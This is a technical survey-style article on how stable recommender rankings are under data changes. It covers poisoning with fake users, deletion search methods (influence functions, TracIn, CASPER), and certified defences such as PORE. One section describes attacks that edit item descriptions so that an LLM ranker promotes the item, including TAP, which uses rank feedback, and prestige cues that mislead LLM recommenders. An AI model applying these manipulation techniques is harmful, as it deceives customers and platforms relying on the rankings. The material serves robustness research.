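|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 | 464.7 | 380.7 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 | 538.3 | 527.3 |
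| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 | 443.3 | 523.7 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 | 541.4 | 550.1 |

The white-box attack always did more damage with OPT, but with POINTER the black-box attack did more damage to HybridMF and AMR. A platform that had run only the white-box POINTER test on HybridMF would have reported a worst-case average rank of 464.7, although an attacker with less knowledge could reach 380.7.

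The black-box attacker also sees more than the definition suggests. Oh, Verma and Kumar train the surrogate on the scores returned by recommenders that don't use the order of purchases, such as HybridMF. They allow up to 5,000 fake users with 50 queries each, or 250,000 queries in total. The comparison shows how much an attacker loses without gradients, but not how much they lose by seeing positions instead of scores.

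*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing an item's description so that a language model ranks it higher in a list of up to ten. One of them, TAP, uses only the item's position in the ranking. A second language model proposes additions to the description, and TAP keeps and further develops those that give the item the best average position over two random orderings of the list. This took about 74 ranking requests per item.

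The measure of success was the number of places an item gained divided by the most it could gain, which is nine in a list of ten. TAP scored 0.179, equivalent to a gain of 1.6 places, and moved 24% of items to first place. Asking the same language model for one persuasive addition, without any feedback, scored 0.053. General rewriting in a more appealing style scored 0.125, and TAP's lead over it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

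Three attacks that used the ranker's parameters scored only 0.013 to 0.031. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) had introduced one of them, RAF, as stronger than earlier methods. But these attackers didn't know the prompt that the platform gave the ranker, whereas TAP could test its additions under that prompt. The benchmark shows that direct feedback can help an attacker more than knowing the ranker's parameters but not its prompt. It doesn't test full white-box access, which a platform's own team would have because it would know both.

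The evaluation method can matter more than the attack. Nimase and colleagues scored texts from one of the parameter-based attacks with that attack's original evaluation script and then with their own. The average gain was 0.25 with the original script and 0.05 with theirs, which used a different prompt format and took the median rank over ten random orderings. They varied the order because language models tend to rank items higher when they appear in certain places in the prompt. A seller who checks a product's rank only once could mistake this effect of prompt order for the result of an edit.

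The rankers in *GEO-Bench* were small models by 2026 standards, but larger ones are vulnerable to item text too. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) asked models to assess academic papers and added cues such as a prestigious affiliation. This kind of cue reduced Gemini-3-pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%.

Text edits also need limits, because without them a seller could describe a different product. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) limits the share of words that can change (for example, to 10%) and requires a minimum semantic similarity to the original text (for example, a score of 0.80). The second limit is necessary because replacing a single word can change the description from a waterproof tent to a beach tent.

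### From one item to everyone's lists

Suppose the seller moves the lamp from far down the ranking to first place for every customer. If the recommender scores each item separately, all the other items stay in the same order. Each customer's top ten loses one item to make room for the lamp, so Jaccard@10 is 0.82, and RBO with p = 0.9 is about 0.74. No edit to a single item can lower either measure further in such a recommender.

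This limit doesn't apply to a language model that reads all the descriptions together, because one edited description could change how it orders the other items. *GEO-Bench* records only the edited item's position, so it can't show whether the order of the others changed. The limit can also fail when the recommender reads the titles in a customer's purchase history. A new title for the lamp could then change the whole list for anyone who has already bought it. The attack formula used by Zhang, Liu and colleagues changes the title only where the product is a candidate for recommendation and leaves the purchase histories the same.

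The seller's test also stops before the platform retrains. When it retrains, the training data includes the new photo or title and any extra clicks the higher position attracted, and everyone's lists can change. The seller doesn't have enough access to measure those changes.

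## Searching for the worst case with full access

The platform's team can measure the changes that the seller can't. It can edit a copy of the training data, retrain the recommender and compare every customer's full list. But each comparison requires retraining the recommender, so the team still has to decide which edits are worth trying.

### Exhaustive and random search

The surest way to find the most damaging single deletion is to retrain once without each interaction and keep the lowest S(b), which then equals $S^*$. This result is exact for one training recipe, meaning a fixed seed, starting parameters, batch order and number of passes over the data. With another seed, both the minimum and the deletion that causes it could be different.

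The Foursquare check-in dataset in the 2022 study by Oh and colleagues has 192,602 interactions. The researchers trained on 90% of them, so there are roughly 173,000 possible single deletions to test. If a training run takes ten minutes, testing them all takes about 3.3 years on one machine, or 12 days on 100 machines. If training makes 50 passes over the data, restarting from a saved copy of the partly trained model saves at most 2% of that time, because the deleted interaction would have appeared in every pass and the team can reuse only the part of the first pass that comes before it.

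A large company could run a 12-day search, but slightly larger perturbation sets would take far too long to search. Testing every replacement of one check-in's location with any of the 5,596 others would take about 970 million retrainings, or 18,000 years on one machine. Testing every deletion of two interactions would take 15 billion retrainings, or 286,000 years.

Random sampling is much cheaper but answers a different question. Suppose a share q of all deletions push similarity below some threshold. The chance that n random deletions all miss that share is

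$$(1-q)^n$$

If similarity stays at or above the threshold after each of 300 random deletions, the team can be 95% confident that q, the probability that a random deletion takes it below the threshold, is at most about 1%. This is the value of q for which (1 − q)^300 equals 0.05. The bound holds even if the threshold is set to the lowest similarity in the sample.

On Foursquare, 1% is about 1,730 deletions, and any of them could be far worse than everything in the sample. So the 300 runs, which take about two days, bound a quantile of S(b), but not its minimum. This is useful for studying accidents, because a mistaken click is not aimed at the platform's weakest point, though an attacker's click may be. Ten times as many runs would lower the 1% to 0.1%, or 173 deletions. The sample would have to cover 95% of all deletions to have a 95% chance of including the worst one.

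### Influence functions and TracIn

An influence function estimates the effect of a deletion from the trained model's derivatives, without retraining. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the total training loss, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on interaction z, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, called the Hessian. Deleting z then changes the parameters by approximately

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta \;\approx\; H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

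Suppose a model has one parameter, the predicted rating of a lamp, and its loss is half the squared error. With ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the best prediction is the mean, 4. H is 4 and the gradient for the rating of 1 is 4 − 1 = 3, so the formula estimates that deleting this rating will raise the prediction by 0.75. The true rise is 1. With 100 ratings and the same mean, the estimate would be 0.0300 and the true rise 0.0303. The approximation works best when each interaction is a small part of the data.

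*Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an influence function for unlearning, which means removing the effect of someone's data from a trained model without retraining it. The paper's formula has a minus sign, which would give the effect of adding a second copy of z. Anyone who implements it should check the sign on a small case like the four ratings.

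A real recommender's Hessian, H, is too large to store. On Foursquare, the 5,597 location vectors of 128 numbers each would alone produce a Hessian with more than 500 billion entries. Zhao and colleagues solve the equation with the conjugate gradient method, which uses repeated products of H and a vector. Software can compute those products without building H. They also include only interactions that share a user or an item with the deleted one, and the neighbours of those interactions.

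RBO and Jaccard@10 change only when items swap places, so they have no useful gradient. The team can instead choose a smooth quantity f, such as the gap between the scores of the tenth and eleventh items, summed over many customers. It solves Hx = ∇f once, then multiplies x by each interaction's gradient to estimate how much deleting that interaction would change f. The team uses these estimates to rank all 173,000 deletions, then retrains without the highest-ranked interactions and measures S(b) directly.

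The estimate is reliable if the loss is twice differentiable, training has reached a minimum, and the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Deep recommenders rarely meet these conditions. Training usually stops after a set number of passes, and the loss has many minima. In plain matrix factorisation, rotating the user and item factors together leaves every score unchanged, so the loss is flat in those directions and its Hessian has no inverse. Adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal makes the calculation possible but changes the estimate.

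The formula also has no term for the order of training, although the 2022 study found that small differences build up from one batch to the next. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) add in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* that gradient-based updates typically ignore the gradients of associated interactions, through which a model can relearn what it was supposed to forget. They treat the retrained model as the ground truth, and a stability tester should do the same.

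TracIn, a method that Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by using copies of the model saved during training. For a training interaction z and a test case z′, it computes

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla \ell(z',\theta_i)$$

where θᵢ are the parameters at the i-th saved point and ηᵢ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on z also lowers the loss on z′. TracIn doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but it describes only the original run. It can't account for how later steps would have differed without z. It also measures loss, which depends mostly on the next item's score, while a stability test is about the order of the whole list.

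### Deleting a small group of interactions

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, extend the influence function to groups of data points. They ask how far a study's conclusion could move if someone dropped the small share of its data that would change the conclusion most. Checking every group is impractical even for small studies. With 400 data points, there are more than a billion groups of four, and checking them at one second each would take over 33 years.

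They give every data point a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the point stays and 0 if it goes, and choose a quantity φ that they want to increase. Near the full dataset, φ is roughly linear in the weights:

$$\phi(w)\approx\phi(1)+\sum_n (w_n-1)\,\psi_n,\qquad \psi_n=\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_n}\bigg|_{w=1}$$

Dropping point n changes φ by about −ψₙ, so the most damaging group of m points is the m points with the most negative values of ψ. Sorting the points by ψ finds them without searching through billions of groups. Repeating the analysis once without those points then gives an actual change in φ, and the largest possible change must be at least that big. In a stability test, this is the familiar upper bound on $S^*$.

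One of their examples is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The loans appeared to reduce business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing fifteen changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

Broderick and colleagues also show that this sensitivity persists in large datasets if the share of dropped points stays the same, and that it depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data. For a recommender, the effect is the gap between two items' scores, so the order of two items with close scores may remain easy to reverse however many interactions the platform collects.

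Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, apply the method to rankings. Chatbot Arena, a public website, asks visitors which of two language models gave the better answer. It gives each model a score θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The top k can change only if a model inside it falls below one outside it. The researchers therefore check pairs of one model inside and one outside, starting with those whose scores are closest. For each pair, they find the votes that most support the current order, delete them and recalculate all the scores.

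Deleting 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. In all nine datasets, which included basketball and tennis results, the method found a group of votes or match results whose deletion changed the leader, and recalculating the rankings confirmed every change.

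The worst case is harder to find for a recommender than for Chatbot Arena, which has only one ranking. A recommender has a ranking for every customer, and a deletion that disturbs one customer's list may barely affect another's. On Foursquare, a single top ten gives 55,870 pairs of one item inside the list and one outside it. The vote model's loss also has a single minimum, so the approximation suits it much better than it suits a deep recommender's loss.

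The approximation can miss serious problems even in simple models. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear regression. In one failure case, a point is so extreme that it pulls the line onto itself. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to ten points at (1, −1) and one at (100, 100). The slope is 0.998. Removing the far point would change the slope to −1, but the point's influence score predicts a change of only 0.002 because the line passes so close to the point.

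Even an exact calculation of the effect of deleting each point can miss a group of points with a large joint effect, a problem called masking. If there are two points at (100, 100), deleting either one changes the slope by 0.001, while deleting both changes it to −1. In a recommender, two customers with the same unusual history could mask each other.

Greedy removal handles this example. It deletes the point with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects of the remaining points and repeats. In the 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, a greedy method that calculates each point's effect exactly was the only one to pass every test. For a deep recommender, calculating exact effects would take 173,000 retrainings for each deletion. A faster version retrains once per deletion and estimates the remaining points' effects with influence scores, but errors in those scores can affect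 which points it deletes.

### Optimising fake users

The team's perturbation set also includes everything the rival could do, such as adding 100 fake customers. Two-level optimisation searches this part of the set. RevAdv, the attack that SharpAP modifies, is an example from a 2020 paper by Tang, Wen and Wang. If D is the real data and F the fake users' data, the problem is

$$\min_F\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^*(F)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(F)=\arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{train}}(D\cup F,\,\theta)$$

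The inner level trains the recommender, and the outer level adjusts the fake users. To make gradients possible, the search treats each fake purchase as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. After training, it works backwards through the training steps to calculate how each number affected the attack loss. It then adjusts the numbers, retrains the recommender and repeats. At the end, it rounds each number to 0 (no purchase) or 1 (purchase).

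An outsider has to run this search on a surrogate model, but the platform can use its own model and data, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from one model to another. The platform should also replace the usual attack loss, which rewards the promotion of chosen items, with a smooth measure of how far all lists have moved. The search may still miss the worst case, because it can settle on fake users that no small adjustment improves, even if a completely different set would do more damage. The rounding can also weaken the attack.

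One search with 100 adjustments takes about 17 hours if each training run takes ten minutes. Working back through a long training run also needs a lot of memory, so implementations often go back through only the last few steps, which makes the gradient less accurate.

### How CASPER chooses an interaction

CASPER, the search method in the 2022 study, builds a graph with one node for each training interaction. It draws arrows from each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the same item's next interaction. An interaction's cascading score is the number of later interactions reachable by following the arrows. CASPER changes the interaction with the highest score, on the theory that this will disturb the most later training.

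Suppose users A, B and C buy items p, q and r in this order:

| Interaction, in time order | Same user's next | Same item's next | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-p | A-q | B-p | 5 |
| B-p | B-r | none | 2 |
| A-q | none | C-q | 2 |
| C-q | C-r | none | 1 |
| B-r | none | C-r | 1 |
| C-r | none | none | 0 |

A-p leads directly to A-q and B-p. A-q leads to C-q, B-p leads to B-r, and both paths end at C-r. A-p therefore has five descendants, and CASPER would choose it. A diagram in the 2022 paper also counts the interaction itself, which would make the score six.

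CASPER needs to score only interactions that no arrow points to, because any other interaction has a predecessor that reaches everything it does, plus one more interaction. This keeps the method fast. In tests with 10,000 to 1,000,000 music plays, the running time grew almost in proportion to the data.

All of this takes data but no parameters. If a model uses only each user's latest 50 interactions, the graph includes only those.

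The cascading score counts the interactions a change can reach but doesn't measure how strongly the change affects them. A routine purchase and a very strange one get the same score if they have equivalent positions in the graph. In a large, well-connected dataset, many early interactions probably reach almost everything that follows, so their scores may hardly differ. The theory also assumes that the model trains on its data in time order.

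### Results on Foursquare

Oh and colleagues compared CASPER with other ways of choosing one interaction to delete. RevAdv designs fake users instead of deleting interactions, so they used it to design one, then deleted the first interaction of the most similar real user. For TracIn, they deleted the interaction it rated most important for reducing the training loss.

The models were LSTM, JODIE and LatentCross, which use recurrent networks, and TiSASRec, which uses attention and the time between interactions. The table gives the average RBO over three runs. A lower RBO means more damage.

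| Deleted interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| A random user's first | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| A random user's last | 0.776 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.961 |
| Chosen by TracIn | 0.773 | 0.855 | 0.871 | 0.963 |
| Chosen by adapted RevAdv | 0.779 | 0.891 | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| Chosen by CASPER | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |

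Of the four models, LatentCross had the most stable lists under random deletions and the least stable under CASPER's. A platform that compared the models using only random deletions would have picked the one whose lists were least stable in the worst known case.

TracIn, unlike CASPER, uses the model's gradients, but the interaction it chose for LatentCross did less damage than a random one. For JODIE, the adapted RevAdv did more damage than CASPER (an RBO of 0.719 versus 0.790). If the researchers had run only CASPER, their upper bound on JODIE's worst-case stability would have been at least 0.071 too high.

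All six choices gave almost the same result for LSTM. The model may react the same way to any small disturbance, which the team could check against the noise floor. LSTM and TiSASRec use only each user's latest 50 interactions, and Oh and colleagues suggest that this limits how far a change can cascade.

When CASPER chose the interaction, replacing its item with the least popular location did far more damage to LatentCross and JODIE than deleting the interaction, lowering RBO to 0.519 and 0.523 respectively. For LSTM and TiSASRec, replacement and deletion differed by no more than 0.01. When the interaction and the new location were both random, replacement left RBO at 0.949 for LatentCross and 0.941 for JODIE, which was less damage than deleting a random interaction did. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unpopular item changes the user's vector, and therefore the model, more than a familiar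 one does. For LSTM, however, a popular replacement did slightly more damage (RBO 0.756) than an unpopular one (0.762).

Damage to LatentCross also grew almost in proportion to the number of interactions CASPER deleted, from one to eight. CASPER chose the interactions with the highest individual scores, so it could miss groups whose members mask each other's effects.

### Unequal effects on users

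Oh and colleagues divided users by how accurately LatentCross predicted their next item and compared the top 20%, the bottom 20% and everyone in between. After CASPER's deletion, the bottom 20% had the lowest Jaccard@10, meaning the least stable lists, on both the check-in and the music data. On the check-in data, this was true whichever method chose the deletion. *FINEST* reports the same pattern for BERT4Rec on the music data, with a relative difference in stability of 143% between the high- and low-accuracy groups.

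A likely reason is that the model gives many items similar scores for these users, which makes the items easy to reorder. The 2022 paper cites a similar result by Black and Fredrikson, who found that removing one training example mostly affects predictions made with low confidence.

Random deletions produce the same pattern, so CASPER's effect may not be specific to these users. Their lists may change whenever the platform retrains. The team should check this by comparing the same groups after retraining with a different seed. The unstable recommendations are a problem for the users either way.

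### Testing the worst-case claim

One of the paper's peer reviewers found its main result unsurprising, since a method that looks for damaging changes will find worse ones than chance does. The reviewer also asked for variances and significance tests, but the published comparison includes neither, so differences as small as the one between 0.771 and 0.773 for LSTM mean very little. Another objection was that interactions arriving in the wrong order are a more common problem than the changes the study makes. Oh and colleagues list reordering as future work.

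The expectation that CASPER would always beat chance turned out to be wrong. *FINEST* tests ordinary recommenders before stabilising them, once with random deletions and once with CASPER's. These are the results without any stabilisation:

| Data | Model | Random deletions, RBO / Jaccard@10 | CASPER deletions, RBO / Jaccard@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | TiSASRec | 0.753 / 0.275 | 0.694 / 0.200 |
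| LastFM (music) | BERT4Rec | 0.754 / 0.316 | 0.754 / 0.316 |
| LastFM (music) | LSTM | 0.769 / 0.269 | 0.700 / 0.172 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.768 / 0.273 | 0.779 / 0.284 |
| Foursquare | BERT4Rec | 0.795 / 0.354 | 0.796 / 0.357 |
| Foursquare | LSTM | 0.710 / 0.168 | 0.646 / 0.114 |

CASPER did clearly more damage than random deletions in three of the six comparisons. It did almost the same damage for BERT4Rec and slightly less for TiSASRec on Foursquare. Yet *FINEST* describes changing the interaction with the highest cascading score as producing the largest change in recommendations.

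The experiment doesn't test that claim directly, because it deletes 0.1% of the training interactions (about 170 on Foursquare) instead of just one. It does show that high cascading scores don't reliably identify the most damaging deletions. Each figure is an average of three runs, so if CASPER's average similarity is higher than the random average, in at least one pair of runs a random set of deletions did more damage than the set CASPER chose.

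The difference of 0.011 for TiSASRec may only be variation between runs. Even so, CASPER found nothing worse than an average random draw for that model, and the worst possible set of 170 deletions must be at least as damaging as the worst random set. BERT4Rec learns by predicting hidden items from the items on both sides, so the time-ordered graph may be a poor guide to its training.

The researchers had the complete data and could retrain at will, but the lowest similarity they found still depended on how they searched. A team with full access can measure any change accurately, but it still needs a way to choose which changes to measure.

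### Combining and calibrating the methods

Because no method was best for every model, the team should use several and report the lowest similarity that any of them finds. Adding another method can only tighten the upper bound on $S^*$. The methods should include at least one that doesn't rely on gradients and one that doesn't rely on the order of the data.

The team should also test more than each method's favourite. Influence functions, TracIn and CASPER all rank candidates, and the most damaging deletion may be in 20th place. A plan for a dataset the size of Foursquare might look like this:

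| Deletions to test | Retrainings | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 50 hours |
| Top 50 by influence function | 50 | 8 hours |
| Top 50 by TracIn | 50 | 8 hours |
| Top 50 by CASPER | 50 | 8 hours |
| Other interactions by the users whose deletions did most damage | 50 | 8 hours |

This takes about three and a half days, plus the time to calculate the rankings. The random sample is also a check on the other methods. If the top 50 by TracIn do no more damage than 50 random deletions, TracIn isn't helping with this recommender. The plan covers only single deletions, so fake customers and replaced items need their own searches.

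The team can estimate how much the search might be missing by calibrating it on a dataset small enough to search exhaustively. This could be the complete histories of 100 customers, with 2,000 interactions in total. The histories need to be complete because a random selection of interactions would break the sequences that the models and CASPER's graph depend on. If training takes 20 seconds, testing all 2,000 deletions takes about 11 hours. The team then runs each method on the same data and checks where the deletions it chose rank in the exhaustive results.

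Suppose the lowest similarity is 0.61 and CASPER's first choice gives 0.74, making it the 38th most damaging deletion. The team then knows that CASPER's first choice can miss the worst case by 0.13. If the most damaging of its top 50 choices gives 0.63, testing all 50 reduces the gap to 0.02.

Random search will look more effective on the small dataset in this exercise than it would on a large one. A sample of 300 deletions covers 15% of the small dataset, and its most damaging deletion will typically be about the seventh worst overall. On Foursquare, a sample of the same size covers less than 0.2% of the deletions, and its most damaging one will typically be about the 575th worst.

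The team also can't subtract the gap of 0.13 from its result on the full data, because each interaction carries more weight in a small dataset and the methods may perform better or worse on a large one. The calibration still helps the team choose methods and decide how many candidates to test.

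## Proving a floor under stability

The lowest similarity found is only an upper bound on $S^*$, no matter how many search methods the team combines. A certificate provides a lower bound. It is a proof that S(b) is at least some value L for every change b in the perturbation set, including changes nobody has tried, so $S^* \ge L$. The bound L = 0 always holds, so a certificate is useful only if L is greater than 0.

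Such a proof is hard to find for an ordinary deep recommender, because the effects of small changes in the data can build up unpredictably over a long training run. PORE instead builds a different kind of recommender, whose response to fake users is easier to bound.

### Voting among many recommenders

If only a few users are fake, a small random group of users will often include none of them, and a recommender trained on that group alone is unaffected by the attack. Jia and colleagues use this to produce recommendations by vote:

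1. Draw s users at random and train a recommender on their ratings, using any algorithm. Repeat this with many different groups.
2. Let each recommender nominate N′ items for every user in its group. It nominates nothing for anyone else.
3. Recommend to each user the N items with the most nominations.

The guarantee is a pair of numbers (e, r). If $\mathcal{T}(M',u)$ is the list that user u gets by this vote from the data M′, and $I_u$ is a fixed set of items, then

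$$\min_{M'\in\mathcal{L}(M,e)}\;|I_u\cap\mathcal{T}(M',u)|\;\ge\; r$$

For a stability test, $I_u$ is the user's top N items before the attack. At least r of those items stay in the top N, whatever ratings up to e fake users submit. This r is called the certified intersection size, and it has its own value for each user.

Suppose Fay's shop has 6,040 customers and 3,952 items, the size of MovieLens 1M, and trains each recommender on 200 customers. If 10 fake customers join, about 72% of the possible groups that include Fay contain none of them. Recommenders trained on these clean groups nominate the same items for her as before. PORE assumes that the attacker fully controls the nominations from the other 28%, or about 40 for every 100 that Fay receives from clean groups.

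In this example, each recommender nominates one item per customer. Before the attack, the items in Fay's top ten have 20%, 14%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 3% of her nominations, and ten other items have 2% each. If only three of her original items stayed in the top ten, seven outsiders would have entered and at least one of her four strongest items would have dropped out. That item still has at least 8 nominations for every 100 clean ones, so each outsider would need at least 8 to replace it. The seven outsiders start with 2 each and can share 40 more, which gives them an average of only 7.7. At least four of Fay's items therefore survive. A fifth isn't guaranteed, because six outsiders could each reach 8.6 and overtake her fifth item, which has 7.

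Attacks are measured by Jaccard similarity, and a list that keeps at least r of its N items has a similarity of at least r/(2N − r) to the original. The table repeats the calculation for larger attacks.

| Fake customers | Clean groups, among those with Fay | Attacker's nominations per 100 clean ones | r | Jaccard@10 is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 40 | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| 20 | 51% | 95 | 2 | 2/18 = 0.11 |
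| 30 | 37% | 173 | 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 |
| 40 | 26% | 280 | 0 | 0 |

The average of these Jaccard floors over all users is a floor under $S^*$, and the lowest is a floor under $W^*$. The tester should convert each user's r before averaging. If half the users have r = 4 and half have r = 0, the average floor is 0.125, whereas converting the average r of 2 gives only 0.111. The certificate doesn't cover the order of the surviving items, so it gives a weaker floor for RBO. With r = 2 and p = 0.9, RBO over the whole catalogue could be as low as 0.05, and FRBO@10, which counts only the ten visible places, could be as low as 0.01.

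### The general condition

Let κ be the share of all groups that contain no fake user:

$$\kappa=\binom{n}{s}\Big/\binom{n+e}{s}$$

Let $p_i$ be the share of all groups whose recommender nominated item i for user u before the attack. The proof works by contradiction. If fewer than r of the user's original items survived, at least N − r + 1 outsiders would be in the new list, and each would have at least as many nominations as the original item in place r. That item keeps a share of at least $\kappa\,p_{(r)}$ from the clean groups. Let H be the c weakest of the N − r + 1 strongest outsiders. They keep their own clean nominations and can at most divide everything that the contaminated groups nominate. PORE therefore certifies r if, for some c from 1 to N − r + 1,

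$$\kappa\,p_{(r)} \;>\; \frac{1}{c}\left[\kappa\sum_{j\in H}p_j \;+\; N'\left(\frac{s}{n+e}-\kappa\,\frac{s}{n}\right)\right]$$

The last bracket is the share of groups that contain both u and a fake user. When N′ is above 1, a second bound uses the fact that a recommender can nominate each item only once. Jia and colleagues derive both bounds by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two probability distributions apart, to handle several items at once.

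The guarantee is useful because the proof handles the items together. If it bounded each outsider separately, it would have to allow each one all 40 of the attacker's nominations. Each could then reach 42 and overtake even Fay's top item, so r would be 0. Jia and colleagues compared PORE with a method for classifiers that bounds items separately. On MovieLens 10M, the other method's certified accuracy fell to zero with a single fake user.

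### Estimating the votes

The formula requires exact vote shares, but computing them would mean training a recommender on each of the about 10³⁸⁰ possible sets of 200 customers from 6,040. Jia and colleagues instead train T recommenders, 100,000 by default, and count how often each item is nominated. They then use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn each count into a confidence bound on the true share, using the lower bound for the user's own items and the upper bound for outsiders.

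Any of these bounds could be wrong by chance, so the method divides a total error probability α equally among all user-item pairs. With α = 0.001, the probability that at least one user's r is wrong is at most 0.1%. For 6,040 users and 3,952 items, each bound is allowed an error probability of about one in 24 billion, which makes the bounds very cautious.

In the shop, Fay appears in about 3,300 of the 100,000 groups. Her fourth item receives about 265 nominations from those groups, or 8%, but the cautious lower bound on its true share is only about 5%. An outside item with 2% could have a true share as high as 4%. Allowing for this uncertainty lowers Fay's r from 4 to 2 for an attack with 10 fake customers. Using a million recommenders would raise it to 3.

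The theorem concerns the list that all possible groups would choose together, but the platform displays the list chosen by its own sample of groups. Two items with nearly equal votes may therefore appear in a different order in the two lists. Random seeds cause the same kind of difference, because the proof allows randomised training by averaging vote shares over seeds as well as groups, and a finite sample only approximates that average.

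### Accuracy and guarantees on MovieLens

Jia and colleagues tested PORE with an item-based recommender and with BPR, which trains a model to score items a user chose above items they didn't. The table shows precision@10 without an attack. Precision@10 is the share of the ten recommended films that the user had rated in the held-out data.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Single recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
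| MovieLens 100K | Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens 100K | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens 1M | Item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens 1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

Voting lowered accuracy only slightly, and for BPR on the larger dataset it improved accuracy. However, these runs used groups of 300 and 1,000 users, while the certified results used 200 and 500 by default. Larger groups make the guarantee shrink faster as fake users join. On MovieLens 1M with 10 fake users, 42% of groups of 500 contain no fake users, compared with only 16% of groups of 1,000.

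Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, compared PORE with a certificate of their own on MovieLens 100K. Their attacker may rate at most ten items per fake user, while PORE's may rate the whole catalogue. Their method randomly deletes both whole users and individual ratings before training each recommender. If it deletes a user with probability a and a rating with probability d, all the activity of e fake users with t ratings each disappears with probability

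$$\left(a+(1-a)\,d^{\,t}\right)^{e}$$

With a = 0.9, d = 0.8, t = 10 and e = 10, this is 39%, compared with 35% for deleting users alone. The table gives certified precision@10, the precision each method guarantees under any permitted attack. The first row gives ordinary precision instead.

| Fake users | PORE | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
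| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

With 10 fake users, about 1% of the real user base, PORE guarantees an average of only 0.15 relevant films per list of ten. One reason is that the dataset is small. It has 943 users, so with groups of 200, the default Jia and colleagues chose for it, only 9% of groups would contain none of the fake users. Lai and colleagues found that the limit on ratings helped more against small attacks than large ones.

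In both papers, $I_u$ is the set of held-out films instead of the user's previous list, so these results put a floor under precision, not stability. Like other accuracy measures, precision can stay the same while the lists change completely. The theorem also holds when $I_u$ is the previous list, so a stability tester can use the same trained recommenders and recalculate r with that list.

### Returning more items when scores nearly tie

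Liang and colleagues take another approach to the near-ties that make rankings unstable. Their method, the inflated top-k, may return more than k items. It keeps the first k − 1 items and adds every other item that a shift of less than ε in the whole vector of scores could put in the top k with a margin of ε/√2. If two items are candidates for the last place and all others are far behind, the method returns both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2.

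Suppose deleting a record swaps the tenth and eleventh items. If the lists returned before and after the deletion both include these two items, they still share at least ten. Liang and colleagues prove that the two lists share at least k items whenever their score vectors are less than ε apart. Among methods that give this guarantee, always include the ordinary top k and treat all items alike, none returns exactly k items more often than this one.

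The guarantee covers removing one data point, which may be a vote or all of one user's ratings, but not adding fake users. It is "assumption-free" because it holds for every dataset, however the data arose and however close the scores are. For each dataset, at least a share 1 − δ of the possible deletions leaves k items in common, so the guarantee does not, in general, cover every deletion. With δ = 0.01, up to one deletion in a hundred could still leave fewer than k items in common.

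When a shop simply counts votes, δ is 0 and the guarantee covers every deletion. For other algorithms with bounded scores, Liang and colleagues use bagging, which trains on many random resamples of the data and averages the scores. This gives a guarantee in which ε²δ is proportional to 1/n. Covering every deletion requires δ below 1/n, but then ε no longer shrinks as the dataset grows, so the inflated list could become very long.

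They tested the method on Netflix ratings. In each of 100 draws, they sampled 1,000 users, ranked 17,770 films by a slightly adjusted average rating, and deleted each user in turn. The ordinary top 20 changed in 12% of deletions on average, and in 85% in the worst draw. With the inflated top 20 and ε = 0.01, the lists before and after a deletion shared fewer than 20 films in 0.9% of cases on average, and in 3.8% in the worst draw. The inflated list had 21.2 films on average. If both lists have 21 films and share at least 20, their Jaccard similarity is at least 20/22, or 0.91.

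This experiment produced one list for everyone, but a recommender would need a stable score vector for each user. The platform also has to display the extra items. If a page has room for ten and the platform cuts the eleventh, the guarantee no longer applies to what the user sees.

### The limits of a certificate

A PORE certificate applies to the voting recommender, not to any single model the platform already runs, so the platform has to deploy the voting system to benefit. This requires training many recommenders. Jia and colleagues found that training time grows in proportion to the number of groups and their size. If one training run on all 6,040 customers takes ten minutes, a run on 500 should take about 50 seconds. Training 100,000 recommenders would then take 58 days on one machine or 14 hours on 100, and the platform would have to repeat this whenever it retrains.

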